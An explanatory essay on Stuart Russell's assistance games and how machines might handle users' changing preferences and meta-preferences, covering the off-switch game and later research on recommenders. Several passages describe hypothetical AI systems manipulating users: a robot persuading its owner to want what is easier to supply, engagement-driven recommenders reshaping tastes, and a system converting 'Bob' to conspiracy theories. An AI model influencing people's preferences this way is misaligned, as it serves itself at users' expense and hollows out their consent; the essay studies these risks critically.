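# Stuart Russell on Changing Preferences and Meta-Preferences in Beneficial AI

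## Why changing preferences are a problem for machines that learn what we want

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that his field has been mistaken to build machines that pursue objectives people write into them. People rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and the more capable the machine, the more damage it can do to whatever they left out. Russell would rather leave the objective unwritten and have the machine learn what people want. This works best when preferences are stable, but people's preferences change, and a machine that spends years with someone will be one of the causes.

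Chapter 7 of the book summarises the alternative in three principles (pp. 172–173). The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell intends these principles as guidance for researchers, not as laws for machines to obey.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean rankings of whole future lives. They cover everything a person might care about, not only tastes, and extend to any point in the future. Suppose you could watch two films, each showing a future life you might lead, in so much detail that watching is like living it. You could then say which life you prefer, or that you don't mind. Nobody can run this test, but Russell holds (p. 237) that the question has an answer, "based on who you are now". This will cause a problem when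 preferences change, because you judge the films as you are today, even if one shows you having come to love what you now can't stand.

### The assistance game

The mathematical version of the three principles is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the form of it that Russell uses; he is one of the co-authors. Russell calls the person Harriet and the machine Robbie. They act in the same world and receive the same score, which comes from Harriet's reward function, a rule that scores each step of what happens. Harriet knows the function and Robbie doesn't. He starts with a probability for each function she might have, and revises these by Bayes' rule as he watches her:

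P(function | action) ∝ P(action | function) × P(function)

In words, a candidate function gains probability when Harriet does what someone with that function would be likely to do.

In the smallest example in *Human Compatible* (pp. 194–196), Harriet values a paperclip at somewhere between 0 and 100 cents and a staple at the rest of the dollar. Robbie begins by treating every split as equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose Harriet values paperclips at 45 cents. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With Robbie watching, she does better to make one of each, worth only $1.00, because he takes this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, bringing the total to $51.00. If she had made two staples, he would have made 90 more, and the 92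 staples would be worth $50.60. Making two staples is the better choice only if she values a paperclip at less than about 44.6 cents. Harriet therefore has a reason to use her actions to teach Robbie what she prefers, and he has a reason to interpret them that way.

Uncertainty also gives Robbie a reason to defer to Harriet. In the off-switch game (pp. 196–199), he can book her a hotel whose net value to her, as far as he knows, lies anywhere between −40 and +60. Booking at once is worth +10 on average, and switching himself off is worth 0. He can also explain the plan and wait, leaving her free to switch him off. There is a 40 percent chance that she dislikes the plan and stops him, for a value of 0, and a 60 percent chance that she lets him go ahead, for an average of +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, which is 8 more than booking at once, because Harriet knows her preferences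 better than Robbie does. If he were already sure of them, he would gain nothing by waiting.

### The assumption that the reward function stays fixed

All this treats Harriet's reward function as a single unknown that stays fixed while Robbie learns it. Russell acknowledges this on page 174, where he notes that adults have preferences they lacked at birth, so preferences must change over time, but he defers the matter to chapter 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the assumption into their definition, in which the function depends on "static reward parameters" that are drawn at random once, before play begins, and that only Harriet sees.

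Changing preferences matter a lot because they can lead to the machines Russell set out to avoid, those that are sure they know best. In his example (p. 201), Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. If Robbie assumes the value is a single number, he can never learn this. More evidence makes him more confident in a wrong number, and as his confidence grows he stops asking permission. He has much the same problem if Harriet's tastes drift over ten years. The hotel calculation also becomes weaker. Harriet's go-ahead is evidence of what she wants on the day of the booking, so if her tastes can shift before she arrives, the +30 no longer follows.

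Researchers have since made assistance games far larger while keeping the assumption that the human's goal is fixed. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, while earlier work had handled fewer than 20 possible goals. Human players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. This is progress on learning complicated goals, but the program picks the house at the start of each episode and never changes it, so nothing the assistant does can make a player want a different one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also fixes the goal at the start, drawing it at random and revealing it only to the human.

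*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-authored, goes further by letting the person's preference differ in every round. The assistant still learns to help nearly as well as any efficient method can. This result assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round, so the assistant cannot influence it. When preferences can depend on earlier rounds, the paper proves "fundamental limitations" on learning to assist well. That proof concerns an adversary who picks preferences to defeat the assistant, which ordinary people don't do, so it doesn't show that helping them is hopeless. But the paper gives no guarantee for a machine that affects what its user wants.

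### Learning what you like, and coming to like something else

People's behaviour can change because they learn what they already prefer, rather than because their preferences change. Russell calls this preference *update* and illustrates it with the durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others compare to sewage. He had avoided trying it before publication and did not know whether he would like it (pp. 235–236). By tasting it, he would discover a preference he already had. Robbie might learn Harriet's preference before she does, if he can detect that she is genetically predisposed to despise the flavour.

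Update fits fairly easily into the assistance game, since both players are learning about the same fixed preferences, but it is still a hard problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that watches someone who is still finding out, say, which films they enjoy. If the machine can assume only that the person's choices get closer to the best available, on average, over time, it can work out which option suits them best. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much they like the other options.

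Preferences *change* when something other than evidence about your existing preferences gives you different ones. Russell's extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery (p. 242), but he thinks ordinary cases are everywhere. Biology supplies a fairly constant core of preferences, such as avoiding pain and hunger. For the rest, he suggests (p. 241) that children watch their parents and peers, work out which preferences would explain how those people act, and adopt them. Adults' preferences keep changing under the influence of media, governments, friends and employers; he notes that many supporters of the Third Reich may not have started out as genocidal. In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he adds that this copying would let cultures diverge even though all humans share a dopamine-based reward system.

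A preference update and a preference change can look the same to an observer. If Harriet starts buying durian, she may have discovered that she would always have liked it, or a year in Malaysia may have given her the taste for it. Robbie sees the same purchases either way. He should correct his estimate of what she wanted last year in the first case, but in the second that estimate may have been right.

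### Whose preferences count

When Harriet's preferences change over time, a machine acting for her must choose which version of them to follow. In 2022, Russell described the options as "H2022, H2035, or some time-averaged H". His example in *Human Compatible* is end-of-life care (p. 242). People's views about medical intervention often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. If the illness has not damaged a patient's judgement, should doctors follow what the patient asked for when healthy or what the patient asks for now?

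In his other examples, the earlier preferences should prevail in one case and the later ones in another. Ulysses, wishing to hear the Sirens, has his sailors tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore whatever he says later. He wants them to respect his present preferences, not the ones he will have under the Sirens' spell. It is hard to fault the sailors for obeying. Between generations, though, Russell favours the later preferences. He thinks machines should serve the current preferences of current humans, and an endnote (p. 320) compares fixing the preferences of 2019 for the people of 2099 to writing a constitution that nobody can amend. The people of 2099 have to live with the results, so they should be able to overrule us "after suitable deliberation". Timing evidently doesn't decide which preferences should prevail. The deciding factor seems to be how the later ones came about,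 which was through a spell in Ulysses's case and would be through deliberation in 2099.

Russell's endnotes point to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020) gives the most worked-out answer. Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who must decide together. Each self scores the options, each gets a weight, and the person should choose the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose Harriet, at 60, must leave instructions about whether doctors should try a gruelling treatment if she falls ill at 70. The numbers here are invented:

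| Self | Weight | Treatment | Comfort care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet at 40 | 0.1 | 2 | 8 |
| Harriet at 60, deciding | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Harriet at 70, ill | 0.4 | 9 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Comfort care wins narrowly, but shifting a tenth of the weight from the 60-year-old self to the 70-year-old self makes treatment win by 5.9 to 5.1. Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves people considerable freedom in choosing the weights, though he argues that past selves can have some claim, particularly when the present self has benefited from their sacrifices.

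That freedom is reasonable for a person making her own decision, and awkward for Robbie. He could try to learn the weights from Harriet, but her weights may change along with everything else, and then he needs to know whose weights to use. He also has to put the scores of different selves on one scale, which nothing in their behaviour obviously fixes. (If the 70-year-old's 9 were really a 7, comfort care would win even with the second set of weights, by 5.1 to 4.9.)

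A worse problem is that Robbie can influence what Harriet will want at 70. If he spends ten years gently persuading her that comfort care is excellent, so that her later self scores it at 10, its total rises to 8.3, well above what any option scores if he leaves her preferences alone. The weighted sum determines how much each future self counts, but Robbie needs another rule for which future selves he may bring about.

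### Why anyone would choose to change

Russell next asks why a rational person would choose to change her own preferences (p. 242). Harriet prefers A to B, but she could have an experience that she knows will make her prefer B to A, and so choose B. By her current preferences, she would lose the difference in value between A and B, so the experience makes sense only if it brings some other benefit that outweighs the loss. Yet people do seem to make such choices, and Russell regards plasticity, the capacity of preferences to be changed by experience, as fundamental, because infants must acquire adult preferences somehow.

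L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) makes the puzzle harder. Some experiences, such as having a first child, change what you care about most, and you cannot know what they are like until you have them. Paul argues that you therefore cannot choose in the usual way, by estimating how much you would value each outcome. She also uses the durian as an example, which Russell discovered after writing his chapter. His endnote 40 contrasts her view with that of Pettigrew, who replies that you can treat your own future valuation as one more thing you are unsure of. If you think it 70 percent likely that parenthood will be worth 10 to you and 30 percent likely that it will be worth −5, you can use the weighted average, 5.5.

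Judging by the off-switch game, I think Pettigrew has the stronger argument where ignorance is concerned.

Robbie's method is to act sensibly on values he doesn't know, and Harriet can do the same with her own. The averaging helps less with the other half of Paul's problem, because the 10 is a parent's score and Harriet is not yet a parent. Whether that score should count for her now is again the question of whose preferences matter.

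Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences to discover who they will become. That may be a good reason for Harriet to have a child, but it gives Robbie little guidance, because it could justify almost any transformation, including ones that are convenient for him.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often acquire a value slowly, by working at it, rather than in a single leap from one set of preferences to another. For example, a student signs up for a music appreciation class because she dimly sees something worth caring about in classical music, though she can't yet say what it is. She may have to promise herself a treat for staying awake through a symphony. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic" because they draw on what she cares about now while anticipating a better reason that she will grasp only later. On this account, Harriet's choice can be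 rational even though she does not yet prefer B, because she already partly grasps what is good about it.

Callard's account of aspiration seems to be the best answer to Russell's puzzle, and it describes a good deal of education. But it is hard to apply for a machine that learns from behaviour. The student nodding off in the concert hall looks much like someone who dislikes music and should be taken home. If Robbie decides instead that she is an aspirant, he must distinguish a value she is trying to acquire from one he has only guessed she would enjoy having. Callard also holds that the student must do the work herself. A machine that gave her a love of music overnight would produce the same listener, but without the process that makes the change rational.

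### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

In a further essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell separates the philosophical problem of deciding for someone whose preferences change from the practical problem of ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The incentive comes from the wording of the first principle. A preference is satisfied when the world matches it, so a machine can improve the match by changing either the world or the preference. If Harriet wants a garden full of roses, Robbie can grow roses or persuade her to prefer gravel.

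In the basic assistance game, Robbie the robot cannot mould a person's preferences, because the reward function is fixed. If the function can change in response to what Robbie does, moulding preferences can become a better strategy than satisfying them, as researchers have since proved. Russell imagines a machine doing this gradually, through subtle influences on a person's surroundings, and compares it to the way culture and propaganda fit people to existing power structures. He believes that social media algorithms already do something similar.

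Robbie's uncertainty is not much protection here, because he may know exactly what Harriet wants and still do better by changing it. The off switch also doesn't help as it did with the hotel, where her decision was an independent check on his plan. Once Harriet has come to prefer gravel, she will let him go ahead with it.

Russell calls it "completely impossible" to forbid machines to alter anyone's preferences (p. 243), because experiences change preferences and a robot useful enough to have around the house will change its owner's experiences. He is therefore interested in which ways of being changed people would themselves accept.

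## Russell's proposal to learn people's meta-preferences, and its critics

Russell suggests that machines could learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about which processes of preference change are acceptable (p. 243). Harriet might be happy for a year abroad to change what she wants but object if an advertising campaign did so. Robbie would learn this about her much as he learns her preferences about paperclips, and would avoid changing her in ways she rejects. Russell calls this "one possible solution" and spends about two pages on it.

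### Processes rather than outcomes

Russell chose the word "processes" deliberately. Suppose Harriet says she wants to want less cake. Russell answers that she already prefers a future with less cake in it but lacks the ability to act on that preference, so the way to help her is to change her habits or her self-control. He thinks a wish for one's preferences to move in a specific direction often turns out to be a preference one already has, whereas a wish about processes leaves the outcome open.

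Robbie can't tell any of this from watching Harriet eat. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what someone prefers and how rationally she pursues it. Harriet's third slice is equally consistent with ranking cake highly and with preferring to abstain but failing. To choose between these explanations, Robbie needs an assumption that her behaviour doesn't supply, such as that she means what she says about cake when she isn't hungry. This is awkward for Russell, whose third principle makes behaviour the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

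His examples of acceptable processes are travelling the world, joining a community that explores many moral traditions, and spending time alone thinking about life. He calls these preference-neutral, because the person doesn't expect them to push her preferences in any particular direction. If Harriet thinks a long trip is as likely to make her more frugal as more extravagant, it is neutral for her in that respect. If she is sure it will make her extravagant, choosing it suggests that she wants to be extravagant, and the cake argument applies.

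Russell points out that neutrality is not enough, because Harriet also has no idea how a blow to the head would change her preferences, and few people would expect it to improve them. He therefore adds that she should expect to be better off in her new state of mind. He compares this to running an experiment, where you don't know the result in advance but expect to gain from learning it. But a preference change, unlike an experiment, alters the standards you use to judge the gain, so it is again unclear whether Harriet's old or new preferences should count. Most real changes will look like losses by her old preferences, while judging by her new ones would allow a drug that left her delighted with everything.

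Whether a process is neutral also depends on how much you know. Suppose ten holiday destinations would each shift Harriet's taste in gardens, five towards roses and five towards gravel, and she can't tell which are which. Given what she knows, a trip is neutral. Robbie knows her well and finds gravel easier to provide, so he books Kyoto, which he expects to shift her taste towards gravel. He has influenced her only through travel, a process she accepts. Russell could require that a process be neutral given what Robbie knows, but then fewer processes will qualify as Robbie gets better at predicting her.

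### Nudges and preference engineering

Russell next considers nudges, the methods that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend for steering people's choices without restricting them. For example, an employer might arrange a pension scheme so that more staff save for retirement. Russell doubts that such methods change only behaviour. If people go on saving after the employer removes the nudge, then either their preferences or whatever turns their preferences into actions may have changed, and he guesses a bit of both. He also objects that the nudger must decide what a better life is, which is hard to reconcile with the economist John Harsanyi's principle that people are entitled to their own preferences.

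He would rather have aids that point out the long-term consequences of decisions and teach people to recognise the early signs of those consequences, so that their choices match the preferences they already have. This is an improvement, but such an aid will predictably lead its users to think more about the long term. If that habit continues after they stop using the aid, then by Russell's own test the aid may have changed what they want.

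Understanding how preferences form would help designers avoid changing them by accident, but it would also tempt people to improve one another's preferences. Russell starts with a mild proposal, that every high-school student might live for a few months in at least two other cultures. He then imagines reforms to increase altruism (the weight each person gives to others' welfare) and to reduce sadism, pride and envy. He admits this is tempting, and quotes Aristotle on making citizens good, but he recommends "extreme caution" about doing it on a global scale.

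His first principle gives a more specific reason for caution. Envious people want others to have less, so a machine serving everyone will find their preferences hard to satisfy. Most people would call a reduction in envy moral progress, but the machine might favour it for the wrong reason, because it makes the machine's job easier, and outside observers would find it hard to tell.

Russell still regarded the problem as open in 2022, when he and several collaborators published a more practical proposal to penalise a recommender system (a program that chooses what to show each user) for shifting its users' preferences in unnatural ways. This penalty does not require asking users what they think of the shift.

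### Asking people first

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to that. Some people are glad that a recommender changes their tastes, and a designer can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones by studying only what caused them. They think the system has to learn users' meta-preferences, a term they use more broadly than Russell does.

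One kind of meta-preference is about a preference you have now. Someone might enjoy a film but wish she didn't (a guilty pleasure), or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself. Another kind is about the preferences you will have later. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A person can have the first kind without the second, since someone with a guilty pleasure may have no wish to lose it. A third kind, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences, is about the mechanism that changes your preferences. These are closest to what Russell had in mind.

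The mushroom example doesn't fit the cake argument well. The mushroom-hater could eat mushrooms tonight without any more willpower, but he wouldn't enjoy them. By Russell's definition, he already prefers the life in which he enjoys them, so Russell is right that the wish reflects an existing preference. But helping him means changing his tastes, and a Robbie who asked only about processes would never find out that he wanted this. Russell claimed only that such wishes *often* reduce to poor self-control, so the example limits his argument without refuting it.

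Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change the user and ask her permission before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content beforehand, though not about its effect on them. The system could also show the user what it has inferred about her. If that includes a taste for 1970s musicals, she can disown it, and the system can treat her viewings of them as an anomaly.

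Consent works rather well as a test for the Kyoto trip. Robbie has to tell Harriet that the trip will probably shift her preferences towards gravel. Once she knows this, the trip is no longer neutral, but that doesn't matter if she still wants to go. Consent therefore seems a more useful test than neutrality for a machine that predicts people accurately.

Asking for consent has practical weaknesses. A single video rarely changes anyone noticeably, so Harriet could agree to each of 5,000 videos without ever considering their combined effect. Ashton and Franklin note that the wording of a question also influences the answer, and here the system would be writing the question. They also acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that a recommender could change the user's meta-preferences instead. Once it had persuaded Harriet not to mind being influenced, she would consent to whatever came next.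 They don't know how easy this would be and leave it for further research.

### When meta-preferences change too

Russell introduced meta-preferences because machines can change people's ordinary preferences. The regress objection is that machines can change meta-preferences too, and adding preferences about those only moves the problem up another level.

Ashton and Franklin partly answer this by arguing that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch, but it won't change your wish to be someone who eats healthily, which would take something like a chronic illness. This is plausible in ordinary life, where hardly anyone is trying to change your meta-preferences. It gives much less reason to expect them to stay stable if a capable machine had something to gain by changing them.

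A stronger reply is that a meta-preference can apply to itself. Harriet may want none of her preferences, including this one, to change by methods hidden from her. She then needs no higher-level preference to protect it, and if Robbie secretly weakens it, he violates the preference she held when he began. Similarly, a constitution's amendment rules can govern changes to those same rules. Harriet could still go through a series of open changes, accepting each one, and end up with preferences she would have rejected at the outset, but this also happens to most people over their lives.

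The reply works only if the rule constrains what Robbie may do. If he treats it as one more preference to satisfy, he can satisfy it by changing it, as he could with the roses. So besides learning Harriet's meta-preferences, the machine must be built so that it gains nothing by altering them.

One could also try to end the regress by finding a point where preferences stop changing. In *Computing Human Ideal Preference, Breaking AI Feedback Loops*, a talk for the Foresight Institute's computation group, Qiu proposes that assistants should learn a person's "ideal preference". This is the state of belief and preference that stays most stable when the person reflects sufficiently and hears Socratic arguments against it. Qiu objects that standard methods fail to distinguish passing wants, such as money, from lasting ones, such as well-being, and entrench the passing ones, which the person later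 regrets. The counter-arguments help because they might well remove a taste that Robbie had planted by flattery.

But stability is a doubtful guide to what matters, as Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out in the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*. Very simple or completely flat preferences reach equilibrium most easily. A machine that pushed people towards equilibrium would risk throwing away much of what they care about, and people who started out very different would end up alike.

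### Bad meta-preferences

Armstrong's own scheme tries to preserve more of the messiness of human preferences. It starts from what he calls partial preferences, the judgements people make inside small mental models, such as that a trip to the cinema would be better with a friend. The machine collects these and combines them into one utility function, which gives every outcome a score. By default, it adds up preferences about the world, but combines preferences about what sort of person to be in a way that keeps any of them from losing too much. Suppose one option scores 9 and 1 on two such preferences and another scores 5 and 5. Simple addition rates them equal, while a rule that protects the weaker score picks the second. A person's meta-preferences can override these defaults if they are strong enough. Armstrong wants a utility function at the end because it is stable, whereas preferences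 might otherwise drift in directions nobody can control.

That permanence is dangerous if the meta-preferences are bad. A man in a sect might, for example, want to change only through the teaching of its elders. A machine that gave this wish enough weight would build the sect's closed-mindedness into the values it served from then on. The problem is worse if there are moral truths. People's rules for revising their values lead them to different values, so some of those rules must then lead to error, and a machine that takes each person's rules as given can't correct them.

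The best reply is that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, as Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, say. The man may also love a sister who has left the sect, and that counts against a rule that stops him from listening to her. This approach helps people whose values conflict but does little for a wholehearted fanatic, and somebody still has to decide how much weight each preference gets.

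Russell's version is less likely to lock anything in, since his machines serve current preferences and keep learning as these change. But two ideas that Russell presents together conflict in the case of the man in the sect. Robbie would have to keep outside arguments away from the man to follow the processes he accepts, but favouring processes that explore many moral traditions would mean doing something the man has refused. Russell doesn't say which should prevail. Robbie could perhaps do neither and just answer honestly when the man asks him something, but that is a rule about how machines should behave, and it doesn't come from the man's meta-preferences.

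### Who decides what is neutral

Russell concedes that some people will strongly disagree with him about which processes are neutral. Parents raising children in a demanding faith would probably expect a few months in two other cultures to weaken the children's faith. Many professors would expect the same, and may like the idea partly for that reason.

In his defence, Russell defines neutrality by what a person anticipates for herself, so people needn't agree. Robbie can encourage Harriet to travel without encouraging her neighbour to do the same. This works for adults who each have their own machine, but not for schoolchildren, whose parents and teachers choose for them, or for a service that offers a single design to a billion people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research from psychology, economics and design and concludes that systems which structure people's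 interactions are "never neutral", because every design makes some actions easier and others harder.

People may find it easier to agree on what to forbid. Franklin and colleagues point to the draft EU AI Act's ban on subliminal techniques that cause harm, and to Thaler's campaign against "sludge", meaning obstacles that serve a company at its customers' expense. Russell expects regulators to prohibit designs that consistently manipulate preferences (p. 252). But some philosophers hold that manipulation must be hidden from its target, while Ashton and Franklin think it can succeed on someone who knows exactly how it works, so people may agree only on the crudest cases.

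### Standards for assistants

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, including Ashton and Franklin, later took a more radical position. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and revise them as they go. A machine can allow for what Harriet has yet to learn by aiming for the preferences she would have if fully informed. But she may also change by drifting, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by adapting to an oppressive situation. Her new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones, so the machine needs some basis other than preferences for choosing which to serve.

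Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align a machine with standards suited to its social role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what you want. When you face a hard choice between options that may not be comparable, it helps you make an informed decision without trying to optimise your life. It lets your values change in acceptable ways and doesn't manipulate you, and it may refuse to help you hurt others. Everyone with a stake would negotiate the standards. They add that developers already do something like this, because the people who rate chatbot answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they personally wanted it.

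This is the strongest alternative to Russell's proposal, partly because whether influence is legitimate depends a good deal on roles. It is acceptable for a literature tutor to try to change what you enjoy reading, but not for a banking app. Public standards also give Robbie less to gain from trying to change Harriet's preferences, since she can't waive the standards for him. But the ideal assistant permits only "normatively acceptable" forms of change, and the paper concedes that it is not obvious how to draw that line. People could negotiate where to draw it, but the regress could then return on a larger scale, because assistants that talk to most of the population can shift the negotiators' opinions.

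Kanwal and Tran, who thank Russell among others for discussions, would have machines manage how preferences form. They treat a person's preferences as part of the state of the world, alongside her beliefs, and model how both evolve under the machine's actions and the design of its interface. The machine tries to improve her well-being over time, subject to five limits:

| Limit | What it requires |
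|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret when she looks back at the end |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to a chosen baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual errors don't grow |
| Empowerment | When the machine is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open |

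Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, but they use the word differently from Russell. His machine would learn meta-preferences from each person, whereas designers would impose these limits on everyone.

The limits work better together than separately. Bounded influence limits how far Harriet's expected preferences with the machine can be from those under the baseline, both at any one moment and summed over time. Suppose the total allowed over 100 days is 10. Robbie could use it all by shifting her taste in gardens by 1 unit for ten days, just long enough to order the gravel, but she would regret this afterwards and he would fail on reflective endorsement. If he instead shifted her taste by 0.1 for the whole 100 days, he would use the same total and she would have no regrets. That would be enough to get him his gravel if she was nearly indifferent to begin with. The sum is also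 the same whether he flatters her or shows her beautiful gardens, although the limit on factual errors might catch an outright lie.

So the limits measure how much a machine changes someone's preferences, but give little indication of whether it should have. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine the right answer until someone decides which changes count as improvements. Much of that decision lies in the choice of baseline. They suggest that the right baseline may be a human tutor for an educational system and minimal intervention for other systems. For a person with an addiction, they think that using no intervention as the baseline would be a mistake, because it protects the preferences that are harming her.

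## Designing objectives that do not reward changing the user

If a machine's objective does not reward changing its user, it matters less whether the machine has understood her meta-preferences. Several of Russell's collaborators have therefore looked for such an objective.

### Penalising unnatural shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, tried to design such objectives for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their main worry was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over the long run. If the reward is engagement, such as clicks, the program has the incentive Russell warned of to change users' tastes, because some tastes bring in more clicks than others. More content may exist for those tastes, or people with strong tastes may engage more than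 people with mild ones.

Before releasing a recommender, a designer needs to know how it would change people. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method infers them from choices. A neural network takes in what a user has seen and picked so far and outputs an estimate of her present preferences. A fixed formula turns that estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the choices in past data. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designer lets it choose the next screen of items, uses the network to predict what the user would pick, adds the result to her history, and repeats.

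The designer must then judge whether the forecast shift is a bad one. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad shifts. They name two paths that they regard as fairly safe and penalise departures from them. On one path, the user's preferences never change. On the other, which they call natural, she could see and take in everything on offer and had full control over how her tastes developed. No data exist on such a user, so they substitute one whose recommender picks items at random. The machine then maximises

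engagement by present preferences + a × engagement by initial preferences + b × engagement by natural preferences

where a and b are weights. All three terms score the same items, the ones she picks under the recommender in training. Suppose a recommender has moved Harriet from roses to gravel, and she now gives a gravel video 8. She would have given it 1 at the start, and 2 after a spell of random videos. With equal weights it scores 11, and a rose video that gets 5 on all three counts scores 15.

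Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. Users choose more predictably near 80 degrees and especially near 270, so a recommender can earn more from them there. Following a model from economics, users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. The results below come from recommenders that trained on the simulated users directly:

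| Recommender | Engagement by present preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans for the long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans for the long run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender drove users into one region of the circle, and the short-sighted one did the same more mildly. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to the safe paths. The high sum of 16.05 is expected, since this recommender was maximising that sum. Its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. The paper calls this drop slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

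In practice a designer would have only the neural network to train on. Recommenders trained this way had true sums of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The network ranked them correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than double the true figure, and so made the recommender it was meant to detect look far better than it was. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, which may not be true in every setting, and that real users' preferences change in more complicated ways.

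Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning promising but the baseline arbitrary. A random feed is convenient for researchers but not especially natural. If nine in ten videos in the catalogue are about gravel, a random feed will show Harriet mostly gravel videos, and her "natural" preferences may drift towards them. The penalty also applies to changes that users welcome. If Harriet signs up to acquire a taste for jazz, every success counts against the recommender, since she wouldn't have enjoyed the music when she started. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. That seems acceptable for a video app whose users never asked it to change their tastes, but it would defeat the purpose of a music tutor.

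### Removing the incentive

Another approach is to stop rewarding the machine for changes it causes in a user's preferences. As Ashton and Franklin summarise this work, Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that a recommender loses its incentive to manipulate the user if it serves the preferences the user would have had without it. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trace the causal path through which preferences change, and prevent the algorithm from using anything on that path to achieve its goal. Under either design, Robbie should get no credit for Harriet's liking gravel if he caused her to like it.

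A machine with no incentive to change a user's preferences may still change them by accident. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the extreme case of a machine that scores well only by acting as randomly as possible. It gains nothing by changing anyone's preferences, yet its behaviour could shift them. The causal methods rely on accidental shifts being milder than shifts the machine benefits from. According to Carroll and colleagues, Farquhar's own simulated recommender suggests that this assumption fails in many real settings.

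They therefore use a broader definition of an influence incentive. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) influences a person if it changes the probabilities of how her preferences develop, compared with the inaction baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy influences her, whether or not the influence is what earns the score.

The definition belongs to a model called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds a set of cognitive states that the person can be in, each with its own reward function. An action can now change both the world and the person:

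P(next world state, next cognitive state | world state, cognitive state, action)

Carroll and colleagues, again including Russell, use the term "cognitive states" because methods that learn rewards from behaviour also pick up moods, beliefs and biases. The model can therefore distinguish preference update from preference change only as well as the learning method can.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

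In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or lets him recover. Bob scores each step as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up the score Bob gives at each step, much as a recommender adds up clicks. Original Bob scores the first conspiracy theory −100. By the second step he has converted, and he scores another +100. The total is then 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. After three steps, influencing him has earned 100 and doing nothing would have earned 30, and after ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him at once.

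Original Bob and converted Bob would disagree about whether this is the best policy. Original Bob would score ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000 and ten steps of inaction at +100, while converted Bob would score them at +1,000 and −1,000. No policy is best by both reward functions, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

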